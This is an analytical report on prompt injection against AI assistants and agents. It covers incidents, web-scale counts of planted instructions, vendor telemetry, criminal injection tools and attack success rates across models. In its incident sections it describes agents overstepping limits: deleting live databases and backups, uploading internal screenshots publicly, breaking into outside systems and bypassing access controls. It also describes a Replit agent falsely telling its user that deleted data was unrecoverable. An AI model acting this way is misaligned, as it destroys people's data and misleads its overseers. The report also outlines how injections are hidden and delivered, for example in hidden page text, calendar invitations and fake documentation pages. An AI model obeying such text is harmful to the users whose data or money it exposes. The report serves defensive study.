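1. getting text into the prompt
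2. overcoming the model's safety training or the developer's rules
3. finding out what the application can access
4. surviving into later sessions, through memory or stored documents
5. fetching new orders from the attacker
6. spreading to other agents, users or applications
7. doing the damage

An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 included more than five. At least 21 went through four or more, according to the paper's abstract. The paper's table adds up to 22, and the introduction gives 15, the figure for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

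| Period | Cases | Four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 |

Going by the sources that Brodt and colleagues cite, 35 of their 36 cases, including EchoLeak and Reprompt, were tests, demonstrations or disclosures of flaws. Freysa was the only exception. The attacks did work on real products, including Google's assistant and ChatGPT, and in that sense the paper is right that the threat is "not merely theoretical". A note in its reference to The Guardian's tests of ChatGPT's search tool mentions a cryptocurrency theft, but the paper's table records only manipulated output for that case.

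The cases also come from a small group of people. Johann Rehberger produced 12 of them, and Ben Nassi, a co-author of the paper, co-wrote three more. The rise in the number of stages therefore shows how far skilled researchers can take an injection once they have access to a modern agent, but it is little evidence of whether criminals have made the same progress.

### Attacks that used an AI tool by other means

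The incident with the most counted victims took place on Instagram. Its owner, Meta, had an AI support assistant that could send password-reset links to users who were locked out of their accounts. Attackers asked it for links to other people's accounts and gave their own email addresses. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that after instructions spread on Telegram, somebody used the method to deface the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. According to Meta's filing in Maine, reported in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, the breach affected 20,225 people and began on 17 April 2026, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it.

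Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the assistant worked as intended and that separate code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. News reports had said that hackers tricked the chatbot. Meta may prefer to blame an ordinary bug, but its explanation fits what the attackers did. They asked for a reset link, which the assistant was meant to provide, and didn't have to get the model to break any rule. The shop chatbot that revealed other customers' addresses also lacked an access check.

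The letter also says that Meta's count of 37 affected people in Nebraska is an upper bound, because some of them may have reset their passwords themselves. The figure of 20,225 is presumably an upper bound too. The attackers couldn't log in to accounts protected by two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

In August 2025 attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. The malware they contained looked for AI coding assistants on each developer's machine and instructed them to search for files likely to contain passwords or keys. It then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Nx's maintainers confirmed the attack, and the security company GitGuardian counted more than 2,000 leaked secrets. Because the malware was already running with the developer's permissions, it could start the assistant and enter the prompt directly,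 rather than relying on the assistant to read instructions hidden in a document.

The attackers got into Nx by putting a command in the title of a proposed code change, and an ordinary script ran it. A few months later, Cline's agent was vulnerable to a very similar attack, with a model in place of the script.

In July 2025, an outsider added a change to Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, that told it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the change in an official release of the assistant's editor extension. The company confirmed the tampering but said that an error in the added code had kept it from running and that no customers were harmed. This case is harder to classify. It fits the definition of prompt injection because neither the developer nor the user intended the instruction. But the attacker delivered it by altering the product, so an assistant that ignored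 all instructions in web pages and emails would still have received it.

Other attacks in this group are thefts of keys and logins. The *AI Security Incident Tracker*, kept by the security vendor PointGuard AI, includes an April 2026 breach of Vercel, a web-hosting company. A tool made by Context AI had an "Allow All" permission at Vercel, and an attacker started with a Context AI employee's login and used it to reach customer credentials. Sellers then asked $2 million for the data, but that price doesn't measure what Vercel or its customers lost.

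The tracker also lists two newer cases, both from October 2026. Attackers stole keys that developers had stored with OpenCode, an AI coding tool, and used them to run up charges with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. About 1.4% of OpenCode Console users had keys exposed, and some found charges of more than $1,000. Attackers also stole credentials from the maintainers of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to different models, and published a tampered release. They probably obtained passwords and cloud keys from machines that ran it. Both cases are reported, and PointGuard AI's short summaries don't mention injected text in either.

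### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database that the software investor Jason Lemkin was using to build an application, although he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

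A similar but worse incident happened at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. According to PointGuard AI, a Cursor agent running on Claude used an access key unrelated to its task to delete the company's live database and all the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had violated every safety principle, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a fluent confession even without a record of why it acted. The key and the location of the backups explain more, because the agent could not have deleted anything without the key, and separate backups would have limited the loss.

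Agents can also expose data while doing what somebody asked. PointGuard AI reported in September 2026 that coding agents had put more than 13,000 internal screenshots in public GitHub repositories to get around a limit in their tools. The images came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records and unreleased features. Most were in developers' personal accounts, where an employer would be unlikely to look. This is a clear case of tool misuse, because the agents had permission to upload files and chose a public place to put them.

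AI companies' own agents have caused harm too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents misused their tools to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no outside attacker involved. PointGuard AI lists several more cases from security tests, in which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta reached real companies' systems. Anthropic's Claude models changed live data and published a malicious package that ran on about 15 real machines. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent got around the access controls on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics and retrieved unpublished files. The files contained no patient records, but the government was not told for 84 days.

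### OWASP's eight incidents from early 2026

Lists of AI incidents mix flaws, attacks and actual incidents, and often include flaws that have no victims. OWASP's round-up for 1 January to 11 April 2026 has eight entries. Claw Times (2026), a news site, describes all eight, and other accounts add some details.

| Entry | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican government agencies | People used Claude and ChatGPT to help break in | AI-assisted hacking |
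| OpenClaw inbox | An agent deleted a user's email | Agent accident |
| Meta's internal agent | An agent exposed code and user data to staff | Agent accident |
| Vertex AI "Double Agent" | Researchers found a way to abuse an agent's privileges on Google's platform | Flaw found in testing |
| Claude Code | Anthropic leaked source code by mistake, and attackers used the leak as bait for malware | Human error, then malware |
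| Mercor and LiteLLM | Attackers tampered with software that AI companies relied on | Supply-chain attack |
| Flowise | Attackers exploited a flaw that let them run code on servers | Conventional software flaw |
| GrafanaGhost | Someone found a way to steal data through Grafana's AI features | Indirect prompt injection |

Claw Times describes only one of the eight, GrafanaGhost, as prompt injection. It calls GrafanaGhost an "exfiltration path" and doesn't mention anyone losing data.

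The Mexican breach is the most serious case on the list. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, the attackers used the models to automate searching for weaknesses and writing attack code. They exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. OWASP classifies the case as excessive agency, disclosure of sensitive information and tool misuse. But the attackers were using the models themselves, and the agencies could have suffered this attack even if they ran no LLM applications.

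The Meta entry has less detail. The newsletter Last Week in AI reports that Meta confirmed the agent had exposed the data to unauthorised engineers for two hours in March 2026. It doesn't report that anyone misused the data.

OWASP concluded that the quarter marked "a clear transition from theoretical risks to real-world exploitation". That is fair for attacks on AI companies and their suppliers, and for criminals' use of models, but the report's eight entries do not support it for prompt injection. The unauthorised release of Cline in the same quarter would have been better evidence, but the report does not include it. OWASP says the report is not meant to be exhaustive, so it can't be used to count incidents. For its next round-up, OWASP selected six cases from April to June and openly mixed incidents with technical disclosures.

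Other lists of incidents also include vulnerabilities and researchers' tests. *Awesome AI Agent Attacks* (2026) is presented as a timeline of real incidents, breaches and vulnerabilities, and its newest entry is a pair of flaws in LangChain's packages. PointGuard AI's tracker has six entries for October 2026. Only one involves hidden instructions, and in that case a researcher stole a test secret from a private repository.

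### What the confirmed and reported cases have in common

The table leaves out cases with no known victim, such as Alibaba Cloud's messages and the failed attack through Amazon Q.

| Incident | Cause | Evidence | Published measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Probably injected text | Release confirmed, injection reported | About 4,000 downloads |
| Instagram | Missing access check | Confirmed by Meta | Up to 20,225 people |
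| Nx | Malware | Confirmed by its maintainers | More than 2,000 leaked secrets |
| OpenCode | Stolen keys | Reported | 1.4% of Console users, some charged over $1,000 |
| Replit | Agent accident | Confirmed by Replit | Records on more than 1,200 executives, later restored |
| PocketOS | Agent accident | Reported | One live database and its backups |
| Public screenshots | Agent misuse of a tool | Reported | More than 13,000 images from over 300 organisations |

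In several of these cases, an agent or tool could do more than its task required. Cline's agent needed to read bug reports, but it could also run commands on a system that shared storage with the release job. The PocketOS agent had access to a key meant for another purpose. Instagram's assistant needed to send reset links, but nothing outside the model limited where it sent them. Ordinary security mistakes made things worse. Cline, for example, left Khan's report unanswered for five weeks.

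Six of the seven incidents involved coding tools. These tools can run commands and often have access to valuable keys, which makes them attractive to attackers and dangerous when they go wrong. They may also be over-represented, because developers tend to notice a strange package or a missing database and write about it publicly. Most of these incidents left obvious signs, such as a defaced account or an unexpected bill, but an email assistant that forwarded one confidential message to a stranger might leave nothing its owner would notice.

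The published figures count downloads, accounts, secrets and images, which can't be added together. Only the OpenCode row includes a sum of money, and it covers individual users' charges, not the total. Neither Cline's post-mortem nor Meta's letter gives a monetary figure for the damage. For prompt injection, the clearest published sum is the $47,000 that Freysa paid out in a game where players were meant to win by prompt injection.

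## How often do attackers attempt prompt injection?

The short list of confirmed incidents could mean that few people attempt prompt injection, that many try and fail, or that nobody notices when they succeed. Counting attempts would help distinguish these explanations. Attempts are easiest to count on the public web, where anyone can search for text addressed to AI systems. Security companies also report what their products detect, and some monitor the forums where criminals sell tools.

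### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of billions of web pages each month. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on nearly 25 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

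The researchers compiled a list of 3,963 suspicious phrases by collecting wording from known attacks and earlier studies and swapping in synonyms. These phrases appeared 27,860 times in the archive. Many of the matches were in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had to work out which were real injections.

The team recorded the text around each match and its position on the page, then grouped matches that looked alike. Two reviewers divided the groups between them, opened representative pages in a browser, and judged whether the text worked as an instruction to a model or only quoted or explained one. Some matches were in HTTP headers, which are lines of technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. The team made an exception for these and accepted them all, because such phrases have no ordinary purpose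 there.

This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one in 124,000 pages and one in 87,000 hosts.

The paper's abstract pairs a larger total of 15,387 injections with the 1.2 billion addresses, and Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) repeats the pairing. But 3,312 of those injections came instead from Censys and Shodan, search engines that catalogue machines connected to the internet. The researchers asked these services only for pages that matched their phrases, so there is no count of pages searched from which to calculate a rate. The larger total is useful for studying what injections look like, but not for estimating how common they are.

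The choice of total affects the website count most, because the extra searches raise the number of hosts from 285 to 2,042. About half of these (1,018) carry the same instruction, which tells an AI system to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely. The identical wording suggests a single operator or shared server software rather than a thousand separate decisions. Page counts can mislead in the same way, since one template that asks the model for a story appears on 1,463 pages, all on two hosts.

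### Who placed the injections, and why

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the Common Crawl injections by who had put them on the page:

| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone supplying content to the site, such as a job advertisement | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user posting a comment or message | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

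Site operators therefore placed about four in five of the injections, more than half of them in HTTP headers. Injections in user comments make up a tiny share of the total but appear on 28% of the affected hosts. They also best match the usual idea of an attack, in which an outsider plants text on a site that someone else runs and readers may trust.

The researchers inferred the purposes from the wording. Their counts cover the combined total of 15,387, and one injection can have several purposes:

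| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain the system message or other secrets | 13 | 10 |

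The injections in the second and third rows are defensive. A site might tell AI systems not to reuse a biography, or ask any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word so that the operator can spot automated applications. These two purposes account for up to 47% of the injections.

The paper classifies disruption as offensive, but much of it is probably defensive. The host counts for disruption and protection are so high that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have injections in both rows. The likely targets are programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train or supply AI systems. A site operator who tells such a program to output random numbers is trying to spoil the copying and probably doesn't care about taking over anyone's assistant.

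Most of these texts still count as prompt injection, but far fewer are attempts to harm the person using the system. Even so, someone who asks an assistant to summarise a page may get nonsense because the page's owner added a defensive instruction to confuse scrapers.

Attempts to influence a decision or a ranking are more clearly aimed at users. Of the 1,521 promotional injections, 502 are demands for positive reviews and 48 promote a job candidate. The researchers found those 48 on 23 hosts, so the CV trick that David C described is in use, at least on public pages.

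### Hidden text and old pages

About 87% of the 15,387 injections were invisible to an ordinary reader. Most of the hidden ones were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, comments in the page's code, and descriptions written for search engines. Putting text there is weak evidence of bad intent, because website owners have long used these places for legitimate messages to machines.

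Injections hidden from human readers are more suspicious. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded the remaining pages in January 2026, they found 2,703 injections hidden by techniques such as matching the text colour to the background, using tiny type, or placing other elements on top of the text. Only 236 were visible to a person. Another 1,583 injections from the original copy were missing, either because somebody had removed them or because the sites served a different version to automated browsers.

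To find out how long injections last, the team looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. The archive had copies from about a year earlier for 8,620 of the 9,676 pages, and 65.8% of those copies already matched the team's phrases. The share was 77.3% for copies from six months earlier and 93.1% for copies from three months earlier.

The researchers began with injections that were still present in October 2025 and could not count any removed before then, so the two-thirds figure doesn't apply to all injections. For the same reason, the archive copies can't show whether the total is growing. Some kinds of injection seem to disappear much faster. When the researchers loaded the pages in January, roughly three months later, about a third of the injections placed in the visible part of a page had gone.

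Many injections stay in place for a long time. A page with an injection counts once, whether it has no visitors or thousands of AI assistants read it and receive the instruction. In the researchers' own tests, though, models seldom obeyed the injected instructions. Injection rates were lower among the 10,000 most visited domains and highest among those ranked between 100,000 and one million, although job listings and shopping sites had relatively high rates even near the top of the ranking.

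### Google's repeated scans

In April 2026 Google described its search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. Its researchers first looked for common injection phrases, then used the company's Gemini model to check whether each phrase fitted the page around it, and reviewed the results by hand.

They found much the same mixture as Khodayari and colleagues did. Some site owners were playing pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include useful context, or wanted assistants to recommend their business. One owner tried to keep AI systems out by directing them to a page that never finishes loading.

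Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to make an assistant delete the files on its user's computer. Most looked like experiments or jokes by individual website authors. Google saw no significant use of the much better data theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using that research at scale.

Google repeated the scan on several editions and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It does not give the number of cases for either month, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also does not say whether it adjusted for the size of the editions, which varies enough that it alone could produce a 32% rise.

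Google's definition of "malicious" is also unclear. Its article applies the label only to theft and destruction, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* also applies it to search manipulation and attempts to block AI systems, which would make the category far larger. In the data of Khodayari and colleagues, the closest equivalents to theft and destruction are 13 attempts to obtain secrets and 157 injected commands, such as orders to erase a database. These 170 cases make up about 1% of the combined total. Even if all of them had come from Common Crawl, that would be one for every seven million addresses searched.

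A small category can grow quickly in percentage terms and still be rare. Google expects attempts to become more common and more sophisticated because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to reduce their costs. The 32% growth only modestly supports that forecast.

### Cases found by security companies

Security companies also have evidence from telemetry, the data their products collect. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, published twelve examples and a breakdown of everything it had detected. The most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI moderation (9.5%). Like Google, Unit 42 doesn't say how many cases its percentages are based on.

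Destructive injections are much more common in Unit 42's data than in the academic study, where injected commands of every kind made up 1%. A security company's products probably encounter more malicious sites than a general web archive contains, which may explain some of the gap. Unit 42 also rates severity by an injection's apparent purpose, so a hidden instruction for an AI system to delete its database is "critical" even if no system able to do so ever reads the page.

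The best evidence of criminal intent is a page that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. It advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement, hidden by several methods in case some failed. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working advertisement checker. The page could be counted as one attempt or 24, so estimates of how often attackers try prompt injection depend heavily on the unit of counting.

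In April, Forcepoint, another security company, published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes injections that the company's researchers found by searching live websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the aims of these injections included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. The ten are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate how many such pages exist.

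Some of them may also be in Unit 42's collection. Both companies describe a page with instructions in its metadata that lead agents to a donation link on the payment service Stripe, and one with a request for payment through PayPal. Adding up cases from different companies could therefore count the same pages twice.

Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, although Help Net Security reports that neither Forcepoint nor Google had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Shared wording is weak evidence of organisation. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their data, and most of those injections came from site owners, who could have copied a well-known phrase.

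Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, the first of which used the fake access key that appeared in the OECD's incident monitor. A news article by Mascellino (2026) adds that the first campaign's site posed as the documentation for a Python software library. The site told coding agents that they needed to buy the key to fix an error. The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text that told agents to treat the imitation as the authoritative site. In both campaigns, the attackers also manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find the pages.

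Zscaler's director of security research, Amit Banker, told SC Media that the attackers may have deliberately asked for only a few dollars, because such a sum might not trigger a fraud alert and would fall within a typical agent's spending limit. If he is right, these attackers had thought about how agents make payments, unlike most of the people who wrote the injections in Google's sample.

### Check Point's fivefold rise

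Web scans count planted text whether or not anything reads it, but a company that filters the prompts going into AI applications can count what arrives. Check Point Research published such a figure in July 2026, reporting the median detection rates for short and long malicious prompts for each month from January to May. The rate for short prompts hardly changed, while the rate for long ones rose roughly fivefold between March and May.

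Even at their peak, long malicious prompts were a small share of the prompts Check Point Research observed. It says in its summary that they were approaching 1% in May, which implies about 0.2% in March.

A marketing page, Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, has the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". Check Point measured long prompts that its software judged malicious, not indirect injections themselves. It reasoned that long prompts more often contain web pages, documents or tool output, where indirect injections would be. The full report says only that the pattern is consistent with a rise in indirect injection.

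Another possible explanation in the same report is that, as companies adopted agents, their prompts came to include larger blocks of outside text. A filter that reads more text is more likely to flag something, including harmless passages that look like an attack. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200, false alarms would account for about half of the rate seen in May. Check Point doesn't give its false-alarm rate, and three monthly figures are too few to distinguish a lasting trend from the effect of one busy customer or a software change.

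The figure is still useful because it comes from applications in use. If most of the detections are correct, a business whose agents handle 100,000 prompts a day could receive hundreds of malicious ones, and attempts would be far more common in application traffic than the web scans suggest.

Check Point's data also cover direct injection, which a search of web pages can't detect. In the attacks it reviewed from late 2025, the most common goal was to extract the system message. Khodayari and colleagues found only nine injections with that aim. An attacker typing into a chatbot can read the system message if the attack works, but one who plants text on a web page usually doesn't see the chatbot's answer.

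Some large counts of attacks on AI systems have little to do with prompt injection. Check Point's report cites about 91,000 attack sessions that the monitoring company GreyNoise recorded against LLM installations in one quarter. The report lists them among ordinary attacks on exposed servers, which don't require a model to misbehave.

### Tools for sale

Criminals are also preparing for attacks they have not yet carried out on a large scale. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes products on closed criminal forums that generate indirect injections (reported in Tarre, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, 30 July 2026). Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Buyers can use the products to hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, and sellers are working on advertisements that would carry an injection onto other people's sites.

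Proofpoint, which sells email security, obtained examples of what the tools make. One is an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement that contains an instruction to send spreadsheets to the attacker. Proofpoint doubts that an AI system would read the part of the file containing this instruction. The calendar tool looks more practical, because some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it. The example also includes an instruction for the assistant to delete the injected text afterwards, which would make the attempt harder to investigate or count.

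These offers are better evidence of intent than a prank on a personal website, since the sellers expect somebody to pay, but they are poor evidence that attackers use the methods. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and says it has not seen attackers use hidden text in email regularly or at scale. It suspects that most criminals have little reason to change, because deceiving people still works well.

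Another reason for caution is the market for chatbots built for crime, such as WormGPT, which Check Point says grew and then declined as buyers found the products technically weak. The market for injection generators could grow and then decline too. But the generators might also sell well even if they rarely work, since sending another ten thousand emails costs almost nothing.

### What the counts leave out

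Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, so it contains little from the major social networks. Google has seen prompt injections on those networks but left them for a separate study. A malicious site can also show its injection only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl's crawler.

The archive also doesn't contain private email, support tickets, shared documents or calendars. EchoLeak and ReLeak began with an email, and the Supabase demonstration began with a support ticket. A web scan would not find attacks that used any of these methods against a company.

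There is some evidence that attackers attempt prompt injection by email. A May 2026 bulletin from Check Point Research mentions phishing campaigns that put invisible text in messages to get them past AI-based filters and deceive the people who receive them. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), published the same month, put the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at only a handful. Neither source gives the share of emails that contain an injection.

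Even on pages they can reach, keyword searches also catch a great deal of writing about prompt injection. In the Common Crawl data, 57% of the matches were not injections, and Google also found that most of what a simple search returns is harmless. Unit 42's article is hard to classify because it opens with a note that orders AI agents not to obey the examples further down, as an injection might, but is meant to protect them.

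Even after reviewers remove false matches, the results leave out any injections that the search missed. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their list of phrases may miss other languages, disguised wording and new kinds of attack, and that the search can't read text inside images, so they present their result as a lower bound. The search is likely to miss the more skilful attacks, because careful attackers avoid well-known phrases that filters would recognise. The EchoLeak email, for example, read like ordinary instructions to an employee. If somebody had posted the same text on a public page, a search for known phrases would probably have missed it.

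## How often does an attempted injection succeed?

Web scans count the instructions people have planted, but a planted instruction has no effect unless a model follows it. Researchers use the attack success rate to measure how often this happens, and the rate depends heavily on the test.

The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, varied widely by setting. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model), reported that all 200 attempted attacks failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives a rate of 80% in a web browser. Anthropic had switched off its extra safeguards in all three cases.

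The three tests used different attacks as well as different settings, so the setting alone may not explain the whole gap.

### What moves the rate

The browser test also covered two other Claude models, with and without the safeguards that Anthropic adds around the model:

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
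| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0.00% |

Safeguards cut successful injections against Opus 4.6 by about 90%, but injections still succeeded less often against Mythos Preview without safeguards than against Opus 4.6 with them. The 0.68% success rate against Mythos Preview represents one success in 148, so one more would have doubled it.

The safeguards helped far less on the graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that attackers who could try 200 times against Opus 4.6 succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A good result for a company's browser product is therefore weak evidence about its other products.

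A more expensive model isn't always safer. Sonnet 4.6 is cheaper than Opus 4.6 but resisted injections better in the browser and on the graphical interface. Letting the models reason at length before acting helped a little. On the graphical interface, it lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 20.0% to 17.8% for Opus and from 14.4% to 12.0% for Sonnet.

The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal and the design of the application. In the TicketOracle experiment, attacks on GPT-oss never succeeded for one goal and succeeded every time for another, so an average success rate would describe neither. On the job-advertisement site, the attack involving a false answer about vacancies succeeded less often against the agent version.

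### Injections taken from the open web

Most tests use attacks that researchers wrote for them. Khodayari and colleagues instead used injections they had found on real websites. They drew 100 at random, all with different wording, and gave the pages containing them to 13 models. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the team checked every answer by hand.

The models' only task was to summarise the page. They had no tools, so they could not have sent an email or deleted a file. A "success" meant only that the model followed the injected instruction.

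The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The format made a large difference:

| Format given to the model | Followed the injection | Run failed with an error | Followed, leaving out failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML, the page's full code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
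| Raw response, including technical headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Khodayari and colleagues think plain text did worst because it lacks the clues in the HTML, which shows when a sentence sits in a comment or has tiny type. Once a program has stripped the code away, the same sentence looks like the rest of the article. Many applications strip the code because plain text is shorter and cheaper to process.

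They also warn that a low rate for HTML or raw responses doesn't prove resistance, because these inputs were often too long for a model to read at once and the run failed. The last column suggests, however, that such failures explain only a little of the difference. Another possible cause is that an injection in a header appears only in the raw response. If the sample included any of those, models given the other three formats never saw them.

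Small open models were the easiest to manipulate, following 4.2% of the injections overall and 8.0% on plain text. Large open models followed 1.2%, and medium-sized ones 0.6%. The two closed models, which can't be downloaded, also followed 0.6%.

That last figure, five successes in 800 runs, is an average over very different conditions. The plain-text rate for closed models was high enough that all five successes must have come from the 200 plain-text runs. The closed models therefore followed about 2.5% of the injections in plain text and none in the other three formats. The 2.5% rate is more relevant to developers whose applications strip web pages to text.

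The closed models also pointed out the injection most often, in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for small models. But in six runs a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

These results are probably a reasonable guide to what happens when a chatbot summarises a web page containing a typical current injection, but a poor guide to attacks on agents. Khodayari and colleagues describe the trials as a test of one component that many agents share, not of whole agents. Most of the injections were stock phrases used by site owners, often to disrupt scrapers, and nobody had refined them against a particular model. Each wording also counted once, however many pages it appeared on, so 1.6% isn't the share of all injected pages on which the injection would work.

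### When people compete to break agents

Attackers in public contests are more skilled and persistent than those behind most web injections. In 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, invited people to attack 22 agents in 44 realistic situations. Andy Zou and colleagues reported 1.8 million attempts and more than 60,000 successes, or roughly 3%. Attackers got nearly all the agents to break their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 tries.

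The 3% is hard to interpret by itself because it combines beginners' first guesses with attacks that an experienced contestant had polished for days, and because contestants could reuse a successful attack on another agent. The second result is more useful to a defender because it shows that an attacker who was allowed to keep trying would eventually succeed against almost any agent of that generation.

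In March, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a later contest that focused on indirect injection. It tested agents that process outside material such as emails, documents and code repositories, so it is closer to the cases in which an ordinary user is the victim. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta wrote the paper with Gray Swan and staff of the American and British government bodies that test AI. This gave the project unusual expertise, though three of the companies also make models.

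Gray Swan also tests individual models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single very strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Competitors, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

Attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed more often than the attacks in fixed test sets. A developer can train a model on a published list of attacks until it resists every one, but the resulting score will mostly measure resistance to those particular attacks.

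Adaptive tests may expose each model to different attacks, so if one model does worse, the cause could be the model, its tools or an attacker who happened to find better attacks. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), an October article based on a study of 14 models, proposes an adaptive method that changes one variable at a time, such as the model, while holding the rest of the set-up constant. Comparisons between developers' system cards can't isolate variables this way, because each company chooses its own tasks and attacks.

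### Leading models in 2026

OpenAI added prompt injection results to the system card for GPT-5.6, which comes in versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on Sol. Indirect attacks, which arrived through tools and outside content, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The indirect rate for Sol is about 75 times the direct rate, though the ratio isn't exact because the tests were separate. The direct rate alone would therefore badly understate the risk to an agent that reads email. TechRepublic adds that none of these rates is the probability of a real breach.

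Anthropic's models have improved quickly on a Gray Swan test of indirect injection. The Decoder reports these rates after 15 attempts:

| Model | Success rate after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's percentages to rank the two companies, because the tests differ. They also don't give the success rate for a single attempt. For Opus 5, the average could be from about 0.13%, if each target that failed did so only once in 15 attempts, to 2%, if those targets failed every time.

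Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that adaptive attacks in coding scenarios succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, so it matters a great deal whether these percentages refer to attempts or to scenarios. If attacks succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, Fable 5 is very robust. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, and the attempts were independent, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in more than half of the scenarios.

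Opus 4.8 is also newer than Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score in the earlier coding test. Either resistance to injection got worse between the two models or the attacks got better. The published rates don't show which, and joining them with a line on a chart would be misleading.

None of 129 test scenarios ended in a successful attack on Opus 5 in a browser. The Decoder's headline suggested that the model "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection. The title of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) is more cautious and better supported. Anthropic chose the scenarios, so they were not a random sample of what attackers might try. Even if they had been, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would pass all 129 about one time in 20.

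In September, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The note concerns alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it also applies to injection tests in which no attack succeeds.

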